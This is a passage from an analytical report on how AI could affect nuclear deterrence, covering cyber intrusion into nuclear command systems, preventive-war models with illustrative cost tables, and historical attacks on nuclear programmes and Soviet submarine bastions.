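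This is good evidence that AI makes ordinary hacking cheaper and faster, but weaker evidence about nuclear command systems. Anyone could read the software in the DARPA contest, while the code that carries launch orders is secret. An attacker would first have to steal a copy or get inside the network, and AI helps less with that when the network has no outside connection. The attacker would also have to learn how officers use the system, including what they do when it fails.

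The defender can use the same models with better information. It owns the code, can search it every day and can test repairs on real equipment. Suppose a command system has 20 serious flaws, the defender's AI has a 95% chance of getting each one repaired, and the attacker's AI has a 50% chance of finding each one. If the two sides' results were independent, the attacker would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one flaw that the defender missed. Similar models probably miss similar flaws, which would lower the attacker's chances. One flaw is also rarely enough to stop an order that can travel by several routes.

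Much therefore depends on how quickly the defender can repair its systems. Engineers must test any change to a nuclear system carefully, so AI may find flaws faster than they can fix them. A state with much weaker AI than its rival has a bigger problem, because the rival may find flaws that the weaker state's models cannot. Even before AI could find such flaws, Gartzke and Lindsay judged contests between a strong and a weak state, such as the United States and North Korea, to be the most dangerous kind.

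### AI inside the command system

Most recent assessments by governments and non-governmental organisations concern whether a state should put AI into its own NC3, which is a separate question. The official American position is that people must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Under a law passed in December 2024, AI should not weaken the requirement for positive human action in carrying out the president's decisions. In November 2024, China publicly agreed with the United States that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons.

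Scharre and Depp (2026) report in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear AI is "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is more interested in using AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Work on nuclear AI continues, though, and they mention the use of AI in NC3 cybersecurity. This fits Kristensen and Korda's view that AI is used mostly for support work in nuclear command.

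*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes how AI could make warning systems safer. Northrop Grumman, an American defence company, has worked on software that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to reduce false missile tracks. Other software could recognise when a sensor is malfunctioning, which would especially help officers who suspected hacking, because they could rule out a broken sensor more quickly. But a program may correctly detect a launch without accounting for the political situation, and officers may rely on it too much. Agahi cites the American use of AI to identify targets in the 2026 war against Iran as a warning against relying on AI assessments without checking the intelligence behind them.

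The Nuclear Threat Initiative considers promises of human control insufficient. Even if a president makes the final decision, AI may already have shaped the warning, the estimate of the enemy's intentions and the list of options. It wants every nuclear-armed state to hold independent safety reviews that cover AI throughout its nuclear forces, including in intelligence and planning. This is a better standard than asking whether a person makes the final decision, because most of the AI that these assessments describe would affect earlier steps.

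AI inside NC3 can also give an attacker new opportunities. Schneider thinks corrupting data is more likely and more dangerous than shutting down a command post. Complex software makes this worse, because small changes to its data can lead officers to distrust everything it reports. A state could therefore be unable to decide whether it was under attack even if all its communication links still worked.

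### A weapon that works only while it is secret

Nuclear weapons deter because a state can show them to its enemies without making them much less destructive, as the Soviet Union did when it paraded its missiles through Red Square. A state that reveals how it can hack its enemy's command system, however, gives the enemy a chance to repair the flaw. Stuxnet took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but engineers patched the flaws it used within weeks of its discovery. If the state withholds the details, its threat sounds like a bluff. Gartzke and Lindsay call this dilemma the cyber commitment problem.

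The danger is greatest in a crisis in which each side tries to make the other back down. The attacker stands firm because it knows it has weakened its enemy's deterrent, and the enemy, unaware of this, stands firm too. Gartzke and Lindsay sort the possible outcomes by whether an intrusion is real and whether the target notices.

| What the target believes | No real intrusion | Real intrusion |
|---|---|---|
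| It has found nothing | Deterrence works normally | War becomes more likely, because the target overestimates its strength |
| It has found an intrusion it cannot repair | The rival can bluff, or the target may fire early | The rival can coerce it, or the target may fire early |
| It has found and repaired an intrusion | Mistrust grows | Mistrust grows |

One objection is that no sensible leader would rely on such a weapon in a nuclear crisis. Lindsay (2019) later wrote that the difficulties of gaining covert control over NC3 "cannot be overstated". An attacker usually cannot test the weapon on the real target, and a routine update might disable it without the attacker knowing. A leader who understands this has little reason to take more risks, so Gartzke and Lindsay's path to war requires the attacker to be more confident than the evidence justifies.

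People do seem capable of such overconfidence. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran a wargame in which 580 players, in 115 teams, acted as the cabinets of nuclear states in a territorial dispute. Some teams learned that they had a cyberweapon that could probably cut off the enemy's ability to launch, some that the enemy had one that could do this to them, some both and some neither. In the more severe of two scenarios, 21% of the teams that had the cyberweapon and weren't vulnerable to one used nuclear weapons, as did 11% of those that had it and were vulnerable. No team without the cyberweapon did. Among the teams that had it and weren't vulnerable, the share that used the cyberweapon rose from 45% in the milder scenario to 82% in the severe one.

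These results are better evidence of how people act when they believe in the weapon than of whether real leaders would believe in it. The game's designers told players that it had a high probability of success, and deliberately made it more powerful than they thought a real one was likely to be. But an intelligence agency that has spent years preparing an attack may also overstate its chances to its leaders. The sample is also small, with 115 teams in four groups, so 21% of one group is only about six teams.

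The vulnerable teams provide some evidence that fear does not lead straight to an attack. Teams that could be hacked but had no hacking weapon of their own never used nuclear weapons, and many of their players said the vulnerability made them more restrained. Some vulnerable teams instead gave launch authority to lower-level commanders or automated the launch, which reduced the danger from hackers but increased the danger of an accident.

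### When spying looks like an attack

Acton worries about intrusions that are not meant as attacks. A nuclear state has good reason to spy on its rival's command network, if only to see whether the rival is preparing to launch. But the rival may need a long time to work out what the hostile software does. Even if it concludes that the software only collects information, the same flaw could let in more harmful software. The rival has also learned that some of its defences have failed. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) examines this problem between the United States and China and concludes that the risk of unintended escalation in a future crisis "cannot be dismissed".

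The danger grows when one system serves both conventional and nuclear forces, which *Escalation through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) calls entanglement. American early-warning satellites would detect a nuclear attack, but they also help defend against conventional missiles. In Acton's example in *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear* (Ploughshares), Russia attacks these satellites so that its conventional missiles can get past defences in Europe, and Washington thinks Russia is preparing for nuclear war. The United States has said that it might use nuclear weapons in response to a conventional attack on its nuclear command systems.

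Hacking makes such mistakes easier because its effects can spread and hackers can hide. Malware meant for a conventional air-defence network might end up in a nuclear one. Every nuclear state except Britain has aircraft or missiles that can carry both conventional and nuclear weapons, and the two networks could be connected through them. The victim may also blame the wrong country. In February 1998, while preparing to bomb Iraq, the United States discovered intruders in its military networks and suspected Baghdad. The intruders were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States.

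The objection that nobody could trust such a weapon is much weaker here, because the victim's fear is enough to create the danger. A spy does not need to rely on the weapon, and neither does a state attacking a satellite for conventional reasons. Acton adds that a state that doubts it could detect a sophisticated attack might reasonably suspect one without any sign of it, and might then blame hackers when an old component fails.

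Kroenig and Massa give a stronger reply in *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?* They reject the idea that a state would use its nuclear weapons simply because it feared losing them, and point out that states have often used systems with both conventional and nuclear roles in war without nuclear escalation. The studies of past hacking that Schneider reviews also find little evidence that hacking makes crises more violent, and people have generally been cautious about nuclear false alarms. This is a good reason to think that one suspicious intrusion would not start a nuclear war. It is less reassuring about a war in which one nuclear power finds intruders in its command system while another is bombing its radars, because that has never happened.

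Russian and Chinese experts take the threat seriously, to varying degrees. Three Russian specialists, including a former missile forces general, wrote that the command systems of Russia's strategic nuclear forces were probably not vulnerable to hacking because they were isolated and well protected. At about the same time, another prominent Russian scholar called cyber weapons probably the most dangerous new threat to nuclear forces, because they could paralyse the whole command system. Acton cites two Chinese scholars who found their colleagues acutely aware that hackers might get into China's system.

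### How hacking differs from finding the weapons

A successful cyberattack on a command system could disable many weapons of different kinds at once, whereas submarines and mobile launchers have to be found or tracked one by one. A rival also has much less to watch, because the attacker does not need to spread sensors across an ocean or put hundreds of satellites into orbit. The attacker might need only a small team, some computers and a model that its country also uses to protect its own software.

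The rival might therefore not learn of the threat until it found an intruder or, at worst, as Acton points out, until it tried to launch and nothing happened. Finding an intruder would at least let it repair the flaw the intruder had used, which is much quicker and cheaper than building a quieter submarine. But its leaders would not know how many other flaws the same AI had found, and the intrusion might not show them where the AI was or even which country was using it.

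## When would attacking a rival's AI programme make sense?

The theory of preventive war explains why a rival's promise never to exploit the AI it is building may not be enough for a government that fears for its submarines or command network, even if the rival means it.

### Why a promise of restraint is not enough

War destroys things that both sides value, so there should always be some settlement that both prefer to fighting. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) gives two reasons why rational governments sometimes fail to reach one. The first is that they hide or exaggerate their strength. The second is the commitment problem, which is that a state cannot bind itself to keep a deal because no higher authority will enforce it. A state that will soon be much stronger can promise not to use its strength, but it will have good reason to demand more once it has it. The declining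 side can foresee this and may prefer to fight while its chances are still good.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) sets out a simple version. Two states dispute a prize worth 1. The rising state would win a war today with probability p and a war tomorrow with probability p + Δ. War destroys a fraction d of the prize, whoever wins.

If the declining state fights today, it can expect (1 − p)(1 − d). If it waits, the rising state will accept nothing less than it could get by fighting, which is (p + Δ)(1 − d). That leaves the declining state with 1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d). If both sides care mainly about the long run, the declining state does better by fighting today when

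Δ(1 − d) > d

For example, if war would destroy a fifth of the prize, the rising state's chance of winning has to grow by more than 25 percentage points.

In this version the declining state makes the offers, so it keeps whatever the two sides save by not fighting. Fearon's model lets the rising state dictate terms, which makes war more likely. His condition is

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning before and after the shift, c is the damage war does to the declining state, and δ is the weight that state gives to next year's benefits compared with this year's. Suppose δ is 0.9 and the damage equals two years' worth of the disputed benefits, a fifth of their total long-run value. An increase in the rising state's chance of winning from 50% to 58% is then enough to cause war.

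Fearon stresses that the declining state need not expect an attack, because it fights out of fear of the peace it will have to accept later. A state about to lose its second-strike capability might therefore attack even if it was sure that its rival would never start a nuclear war, as long as it expected a long series of demands that it could no longer refuse.

Nuclear weapons change the result because they make war so destructive. In Powell's formula, once war would destroy half the prize, the shift in power would have to exceed 100 percentage points to justify an attack, which is impossible. Deliberately starting a nuclear war to stop a rival's programme therefore never makes sense in this model. A limited strike, however, carries only a risk of nuclear war. If that risk is 10% and the war would destroy everything, the expected loss is a tenth of the prize, and a shift of just over 11 points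 would justify the strike. Losing the ability to retaliate could easily shift power by more than that. But this calculation assumes that one raid would settle the dispute, and the rival could rebuild.

### Attacking on suspicion

Both models assume that everyone can see the shift coming. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, note that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investment, which a state chooses to make. If a rival can see the investment, the threat of preventive war deters the state from making it, and peace prevails. If the state can hide the investment, it may hope to finish before anyone reacts. Its rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that the programme exists.

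Suspicion can survive a failed search. Suppose a government thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival has a secret programme to track its mobile launchers. Its spies would have a 50% chance of finding such a programme, but they find nothing. The government should then lower its estimate only to 25%. If the spies would have had a 95% chance of finding a programme, the estimate should fall to about 3%. A state with no such programme therefore has trouble dispelling suspicion when its rival's intelligence is poor, and AI software is harder to observe than a missile factory.

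### The fear of being struck first

In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling described a "reciprocal fear of surprise attack". Two states may both prefer peace, but each worries that the other will strike out of fear, and each knows the other has the same worry.

Suppose a state would suffer 100 units of damage if the enemy struck first, 60 if it struck first itself, because some enemy weapons would survive and retaliate, and none if neither attacked. The state should strike only if it thinks the chance of an enemy attack is above 60%. If better targeting reduced the damage it would suffer after striking first to 20 units, any chance above 20% would be enough. The enemy can do the same calculation, so it has more reason to expect an attack and to strike first itself.

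Scholars disagree about whether this spiral could start a war on its own. Fearon cites Powell's earlier argument that it cannot start one between rational adversaries. Fearon also finds it far-fetched that two states that both wanted peace would fail to coordinate on it. Even in July 1914, when European leaders seem to have held extreme views about the advantage of attacking first, the issue became a concern only late in the crisis. Fearon expects such advantages mostly to make other disputes harder to settle.

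This fear makes the timing of sabotage important. Damaging a sensor network is a serious provocation in peacetime, but in a crisis the network's owner might mistake the damage for the start of a disarming strike.

### Attack, hedge or do nothing

Fearon's and Powell's models of preventive war mainly compare fighting with giving way, but a nuclear state can also hedge. The following calculation is this report's own illustration. It uses invented numbers and assumes that the state wants to minimise its expected losses.

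| Option | Expected cost | With the starting numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | qL | 20 |
| Strike the programme | C + rN + (1 − s)qL | 1 + 10 + 10 = 21 |
| Hedge | H + q′L | 2 + 5 = 7 |

The rival's capability works with probability q, and the state loses L if it does. A strike, by sabotage or bombing, stops the programme with probability s. It has a direct cost C and a probability r of leading to nuclear war, which would mean a loss of N. Hedging has a cost H and lowers the chance of losing the deterrent from q to q′.

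In the starting case, L and N are 100, q is 0.2, C is 1, r is 0.1, s is 0.5, H is 2 and q′ is 0.05. Hedging is by far the best option, and striking is slightly worse than doing nothing. The next table keeps L, N, C and H fixed and changes a few of the other numbers at a time.

| Situation | Do nothing | Strike | Hedge | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 20 | 21 | 7 | Hedge |
| Striking carries no risk of nuclear war (r = 0) | 20 | 11 | 7 | Hedge |
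| Hedging barely helps (q′ = 0.15) | 20 | 21 | 17 | Hedge |
| Hedging barely helps and sabotage is low-risk (q′ = 0.15, r = 0.01) | 20 | 12 | 17 | Strike |
| The capability will probably work and is hard to hedge against (q = 0.8, q′ = 0.6) | 80 | 51 | 62 | Strike |
| The same, with a higher risk of nuclear war (r = 0.3) | 80 | 71 | 62 | Hedge |
| The same, with r back at 0.1 but a strike that rarely works (s = 0.2) | 80 | 75 | 62 | Hedge |

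A good hedge is better than a strike, even one that carries no risk of nuclear war, because half of all strikes fail. Striking is usually better only when hedging works badly and the strike is either very safe or aimed at a rival capability that will probably work.

Setting L equal to N treats losing the deterrent as being as bad as nuclear war, which probably makes striking look too attractive. A state that loses its deterrent can be coerced, but its cities are still standing. In the fifth row, where striking wins by 11, hedging would win if losing the deterrent were less than 45% as bad as nuclear war.

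A state can also hedge and sabotage at the same time. With the starting numbers, hedging leaves an expected loss of 5. Adding sabotage with a 1% risk of nuclear war would halve that loss but add 2 to the total, which would fall from 7 to 6.5. The gain is small, but a state with a good hedge might still try to damage the programme quietly because of it.

Hedging may also have to continue for decades. Powell describes a second route to war, in which a state can deter its rival but would rather fight than bear the cost of deterrence permanently. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of staying ready to outdo a Soviet attack indefinitely might "drive us to war" or into some form of dictatorship. If hedging cost 2 every year, its total cost after eight years would equal that of the strike in the starting example. But a strike may also need repeating, because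 the rival can rebuild. Five strikes that each carried a 10% risk of nuclear war would carry a combined risk of 41%.

### Six tests for comparing the capabilities

The terms in the calculation lead to six questions about any capability that threatens a second strike.

| Test | What it changes | What makes an attack more likely |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the retaliatory force would it expose? | L | Almost everything, with no other kind of weapon in reserve |
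| How suddenly would it arrive? | H and q′ | It works before the threatened state can adapt |
| Can the threatened state see the programme? | The estimate of q, and s | The state knows where to strike but is unsure how close the programme is to working |
| Would sabotage work? | s | The programme depends on a few things that are hard to replace |
| Is hedging cheaper? | H and q′ | Every hedge is slow, expensive or easy for the rival to overcome |
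| How likely is escalation? | r | The state can do the damage covertly and without killing anyone |

L depends on the threatened state as much as on the technology, since finding submarines would hurt Britain far more than the United States.

Attacking makes more sense when the shift in power is sudden. A slow shift gives the threatened state time to hedge. It also gives the rising state years in which it can still offer concessions to make up for its stronger position later, which is why Powell's result concerns shifts that are both large and rapid.

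Visibility is the hardest test to score because it can make an attack either more or less likely. A state has to find a programme before it can bomb it. But if it can see the programme clearly, it can threaten the rival early or start hedging, and Debs and Monteiro's result suggests that the threat will often work without a war. The most dangerous case may be a partly visible programme, where the state knows where the data centre is but not what the software can do.

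The six tests overlap with four variables in a paper from RAND, an American research organisation. Clark (2025) reports in *Import AI 430* that these variables are the nature of the expected shift in power, how well preventive action would work, what the attacker would lose by it, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

The last of these is not in the calculation above, but it can change the result. Suppose leaders think there is a 50% chance of nuclear war with the rival whatever they do. A strike adds only half as much risk, because in half of all cases the war would have come anyway. With the starting numbers, the added loss from striking would fall from 21 to 16, which is better than doing nothing at 20 but still worse than hedging at 7. Pessimism about a rival can therefore make an attack look reasonable even when the technology has not changed.

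### Why the need to attack and the safety of attacking rarely coincide

A state with a secure second strike has little reason to attack a rival's AI programme, even though its ability to retaliate would make the rival hesitate to escalate. A state that has already lost its second strike has a strong reason to destroy the new capability, but the rival could respond with nuclear weapons and expect little retaliation.

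In the calculation, q and r therefore rise together as the programme advances. The next table omits hedging and keeps the other starting numbers.

| Stage of the rival's programme | Chance it will work (q) | Risk that a strike leads to nuclear war (r) | Do nothing | Strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early research | 0.1 | 0.05 | 10 | 11 |
| Nearly finished | 0.6 | 0.15 | 60 | 46 |
| In service | 0.9 | 0.5 | 90 | 96 |

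Striking is better than doing nothing only in the middle stage, after the threat has become credible but before the state has lost its protection. In practice this period may be shorter, since a strike would probably work less well against a system already in service. A state that discovers the programme late may decide to give way.

The window also gives a government reason to act on poor evidence, because by the time it has proof that the software works, it may be too late to act. But in the middle stage, hedging would still be better than striking if it cost 2 and reduced the chance of losing the deterrent to below 44%.

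These numbers assume that the threatened state knows which stage the programme has reached. If it mistakes a working system for one that is nearly finished, it may attack when its own nuclear force is already vulnerable. The rival could then retaliate far more severely than the attacker expected.

### How likely do analysts think an attack is?

In the RAND paper, Burdette and Demelash judge the probability of war over advanced AI to be low in absolute terms. They think preventive war is more likely when a state is trying to preserve a monopoly on such AI than when it is trying to prevent one. In the narrow case, a state that could already find its rival's submarines would attack to stop the rival from developing the same ability. That reverses the usual picture, in which the state that is falling behind attacks.

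Their paper puts the odds of a preventive attack highest where leaders expect explosive economic growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if change is fast and the first state to develop the technology keeps its lead. A submarine-detection programme would not cause explosive growth. Its military advantage could still be decisive if it removed the threatened state's second strike, but that state would have only one specific problem to hedge against. Narrow AI therefore seems less likely than general-purpose AI to provoke an all-out preventive war.

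Others are more worried. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war, mostly because of the commitment problem. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, list preventive war among the risks of a race, particularly if the leading state cannot credibly promise not to dominate its rivals. Both works concern AI that might let one state overpower all the others, a much larger shift in power than better sonar would bring.

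Fearon himself doubts that AI will cause a shift that large. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that AI is unlikely to make any state highly confident that a disarming strike would succeed. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk. A richer state with better weapons can still lose to one that cares more about the outcome. An AI lead would therefore change little unless it removed the other side's ability to retaliate.

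Fearon also thinks that threatened states would have many ways to hedge. He passes on a suggestion to put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarines could not follow. He accepts that the resulting arms race would bring its own dangers. If a state's nuclear force did become more vulnerable, he would worry less about a planned first strike than about reciprocal fear in an intense crisis.

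His argument is persuasive for large nuclear powers with time to adapt. It is less reassuring for a state with a small force, or when leaders overestimate what a rival's AI can do, a danger Karl Mueller stresses in the same volume.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes a war game simulating a race to superintelligence, in which the runners-up regularly turned to direct military conflict. The game shows that players find the logic of preventive attack convincing once they accept that the technology threatens their state's existence. It provides much less evidence about narrow AI, or about leaders who would have to live with the consequences.

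*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. It also says either might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. But in 1962 President Kennedy could show the world photographs of missile sites. A president would find it much harder to explain bombing a laboratory that trains software on sonar recordings, though covert sabotage might never need a public explanation.

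## What have states done when such threats appeared?

No state is publicly known to have attacked a rival's AI programme to protect its own nuclear forces, so the evidence comes from older cases. Some states have attacked, or planned to attack, programmes that would have given a rival nuclear weapons. Those cases show how governments think about preventive attack, but almost none of the targets had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Other states faced a threat more like the one from AI, because their own nuclear forces were becoming easier to find or hit, but they responded in ways other than preventive attack.

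### Attacks on bomb programmes

Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which states targeted nuclear facilities in countries without nuclear weapons. Many of these attacks took place during existing wars. For example, Allied commandos, bombers and saboteurs attacked a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway between 1942 and 1944, and Iran and Iraq attacked each other's reactors in the 1980s. The table covers the main cases in which states attacked, or threatened to attack, because of the nuclear programme itself.

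| Case | What was feared | What was done | What it delayed | Could the target retaliate with nuclear weapons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China, 1963–64 | A bolder China and more nuclear states in Asia | Officials studied bombing and sabotage, then held back | Nothing | No |
| Soviet Union and China, 1969 | A growing Chinese arsenal during a border conflict | Moscow hinted at a strike | Nothing, as far as is known | Perhaps, with a rudimentary force |
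| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | An Iraqi bomb | Israel bombed the Osirak reactor | One route to a bomb, while Iraq pursued others in secret | No |
| Israel and Syria, 2007 | A Syrian bomb | Israel bombed an unfinished reactor | Apparently the whole programme | No |
| Stuxnet and Iran, around 2010 | An Iranian bomb | A computer worm wrecked centrifuges | Probably months | No |
| Israel, the United States and Iran, 2025 | An Iranian bomb | Both bombed nuclear sites, and Israel killed scientists | A few months to two years, on differing American estimates | No |

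### Why the United States left China's programme alone

In 1963 the Pentagon asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, how to "persuade or compel" China to accept a ban on nuclear tests. The Chiefs' options ranged from diplomatic pressure to nuclear attacks on Chinese weapons facilities, according to declassified documents in Burr and Richelson's *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (2001). The Chiefs preferred to act jointly with Moscow and saw "no guarantee" that force would work.

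President Kennedy took the idea of attacking China's nuclear facilities seriously. His aides discussed preventive action with senior Taiwanese officials, according to the National Security Archive (2001), a research group that publishes declassified records. One official raised the possibility of an "accidental drop", presumably a bombing that the two superpowers would pass off as a mistake (Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014)), but the Soviet Union wasn't interested.

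President Johnson's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, wrote "I'm for this" on a memo about a possible strike on China, the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*. But in September 1964 Johnson's senior advisers opposed unprovoked action by the United States alone. China tested its first bomb a month later.

Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, made much of the case against attacking. He argued that the United States could not be sure of destroying everything, that China could rebuild, and that the political damage would be heavy and lasting. He also thought a nuclear-armed China would be less reckless than many officials feared. One State Department study concluded that even intercontinental missiles would not "eliminate this basic asymmetry" between the two countries, and Secretary of State Dean Rusk received it favourably (The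 Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017)).

American intelligence was also worse than the planners knew. Analysts expected the first Chinese bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium, so a strike on the suspected plutonium works might have left the source of the first bomb intact. US Air Force intelligence also misjudged the timing, saying that a test might come in late 1961, three years before it did. A government monitoring a rival's submarine-detection software would probably have even less evidence.

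### The Soviet threat to China in 1969

The Soviet case is closer to a preventive attack on an AI programme, because China already had a few nuclear weapons. In March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on a disputed river island. The Soviet Union responded by offering talks and repeatedly hinting that it might use nuclear weapons, especially against China's nuclear facilities (Gerson 2010, *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict*).

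In August a KGB officer in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed those facilities. Burr (2001) published the American record of the conversation in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969*. The State Department called the question a "curiosity" and put the chance of an attack below 50%. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, disagreed and wrote that the Soviets "would not ask such questions lightly". It is still unclear whether Moscow was testing a real plan or trying to frighten Beijing.

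A 1969 American assessment, the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate*, noted that China's emerging nuclear threat gave the Soviets a reason to attack soon rather than several years later. The estimate also gave some chance that Moscow might think it could hit China's nuclear sites without starting a long war.

Moscow may have held back for several reasons. State Department specialists doubted that a strike could permanently remove the Chinese threat. Gerson emphasises China's huge army and its readiness to fight a long conventional war, since Chinese leaders themselves had little confidence in their nuclear force. The case is therefore weak evidence that a small arsenal deters preventive attack.

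Moscow's threats brought China into negotiations, but they frightened its leaders far more than Moscow probably intended. Mao and his colleagues suspected that the talks were cover for a surprise nuclear attack. They left Beijing in mid-October, and on 18 October China put its nuclear forces on full alert, the only time it has done so. A state that threatens a rival's programme to avoid a war could provoke the same kind of alert.

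### What the raids achieved

Iraq's and Syria's nuclear programmes were unusually easy targets because, as Fuhrmann notes, Israel had to destroy only one main facility in each case. France had supplied Iraq's Osirak reactor for peaceful purposes, and international inspectors monitored it, but that did not protect it from attack. Civilian status would be just as unlikely to protect an ocean-monitoring project if a rival believed it was meant for hunting submarines.

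After the 1981 raid destroyed Osirak, the most visible part of its nuclear programme, Iraq worked on enriching uranium in secret at sites that were harder to find. When American aircraft bombed Iraq's nuclear facilities in 1991, some survived because the United States did not know where they were or that they existed.

Before Israel bombed Syria's reactor, the Israeli prime minister asked President George W. Bush to do it. Bush thought the mission would be militarily simple but refused because he expected "severe blowback" from attacking without warning or an announced justification. After the Israeli raid, Syria bulldozed what was left of the reactor and has not visibly tried to build another.

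Stuxnet avoided much of that blowback. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated that the worm may have destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz. Iran replaced them within months and kept increasing its stock of enriched uranium. The attack carried little risk of war and caused a short delay. A government should expect roughly that result when it sabotages something its rival can rebuild.

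In June 2025 Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites and killed nuclear scientists, and the United States then struck the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a nuclear complex at Isfahan. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by a few months, while the Pentagon later said one to two years. The attacks also led Iran to suspend cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer verify the location of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. By 2026 the United States was at war with Iran again.

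### Could any target have answered with nuclear weapons?

The clearest example of an attack on a nuclear-armed state's nuclear facilities came in 1991, when Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona complex. The Gulf War was already under way, and the missiles missed by a wide margin. Fuhrmann's other examples are plans and proposals. In the 1950s, some American officials called for preventive strikes on the Soviet Union, and after the Osirak raid, Libya looked for partners to bomb Dimona.

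India came close to attacking Pakistan in the 1980s, when Pakistan was about to acquire nuclear weapons. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved a strike on the Kahuta enrichment plant but called it off at the last minute. Pakistani officials considered attacking Indian nuclear sites during the same crisis in 1984. Fuhrmann thinks an Indian raid might well have led to war.

A peacetime attack on a nuclear-armed rival's AI programme would have almost no precedent. The states most likely to build a system that could expose another's submarines or mobile launchers are the United States, China and Russia, and all three could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

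### What the statistics add

The most systematic study of these cases is *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010). Fuhrmann and Kreps compiled every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear facilities in a country without nuclear weapons. This was more likely when the two states had fought before, when the country building the bomb was highly autocratic, or when their foreign policies were far apart.

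Fuhrmann and Kreps estimated a coefficient of 2.845 for earlier violent conflict, with a standard error of 1.006. The positive coefficient means that past fighting made an attack, or a serious plan for one, more likely. The estimate is nearly three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. In 2020 Fox and colleagues reran the analysis with the original data and code and got the same figure, which rules out a calculation error but does not test the finding on new cases.

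Fuhrmann and Kreps found that neither the prospect of military retaliation nor international condemnation seemed to deter states from attacking. They conclude that governments will accept serious consequences if they think a particular country's bomb would seriously threaten them. By that reasoning, a government that expected to lose its second-strike capability might also accept large risks.

But in some individual cases, the expected consequences did help prevent an attack. Fuhrmann reports that the United States left Chinese and North Korean facilities alone partly because of the military costs, and that fear of condemnation helped stop India. The results most likely differ because the statistical study groups attacks together with serious plans. Fear of retaliation may do much more to stop a government from carrying out a plan than from drawing one up. The data also exclude targets with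 nuclear weapons, so the feared retaliation was conventional.

If the three factors also apply to AI, preventive attacks are more likely between some pairs of states than others. The risk would be higher between India and Pakistan, which have fought several wars, and between China and the United States, which fought in Korea and have very different foreign policies. Britain and France would have little reason to attack each other over sonar research.

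### How the Soviet Union protected its submarines

The nearest precedent for ocean transparency is the American hunt for Soviet missile submarines. From the late 1960s, Soviet Yankee-class submarines had to cross the Atlantic or Pacific to bring their missiles within range of the United States. On the way they passed lines of American hydrophones on the seabed. The US Navy used these to direct attack submarines, which intercepted the Soviet boats and followed them, sometimes for an entire patrol (Cote 2003, *The Third Battle*). If an attack submarine lost contact, the hydrophones and patrol aircraft could often find the Soviet boat again.

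Long and Green (2015) argue in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* that the United States became much better at tracking Soviet submarines and mobile missiles than most analysts believed. Ross (2015), whose *Article Review 41* is largely admiring, expects their opponents to object to how often they rely on words such as "likely" and "could have". Much of the evidence is still secret. But the Submarine Force Museum reports that some Soviet missile submarines reached the open ocean undetected. In 1986 the American submarine Augusta was reportedly following one boat when it collided with another, a Soviet missile submarine it had failed to detect.

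Even so, the American advantage in tracking Soviet submarines was probably far greater than the incremental gain that Sanchez expects from AI. Moscow learned how exposed its submarines were partly from John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist who spied for the Soviet Union from the late 1960s until 1985.

The Soviet Union responded by changing where its submarines operated. Beginning in 1973, it deployed 42 Delta-class submarines, whose missiles had ranges of 3,500 to nearly 5,000 miles and could reach the United States from the Barents Sea, and later from under the Arctic ice. The submarines no longer had to pass the American hydrophones, and the rest of the Soviet navy could protect them. This was hedging, though American trailing may not have been the original reason for it, because Soviet engineers had begun work on the first of these missiles in the mid-1960s, before the Yankees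 went on patrol.

One group of American officers wanted to leave the bastions alone and concentrate on keeping the Atlantic open, but the navy eventually planned to send attack submarines into the bastions at the start of a war. The U.S. Naval Institute's *No Bastions for the Bear Round 2* (1985) called such submarines "bastionbusters". *The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan's Maritime Strategy* (Ford and Rosenberg, 2005) says the plan was meant to put pressure on the Kremlin in a crisis or early in a global war.

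Cote gives two reasons for sinking Soviet missile submarines during 30 to 60 days of conventional fighting. It would gradually shift the nuclear balance in America's favour, and it would force the Soviet navy to keep ships and submarines at home to guard the bastions. Relying on bastions therefore tied up Soviet naval forces and moved the danger to the missile submarines from peacetime patrols to the first weeks of a war.

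### China's silos, satellites and warheads

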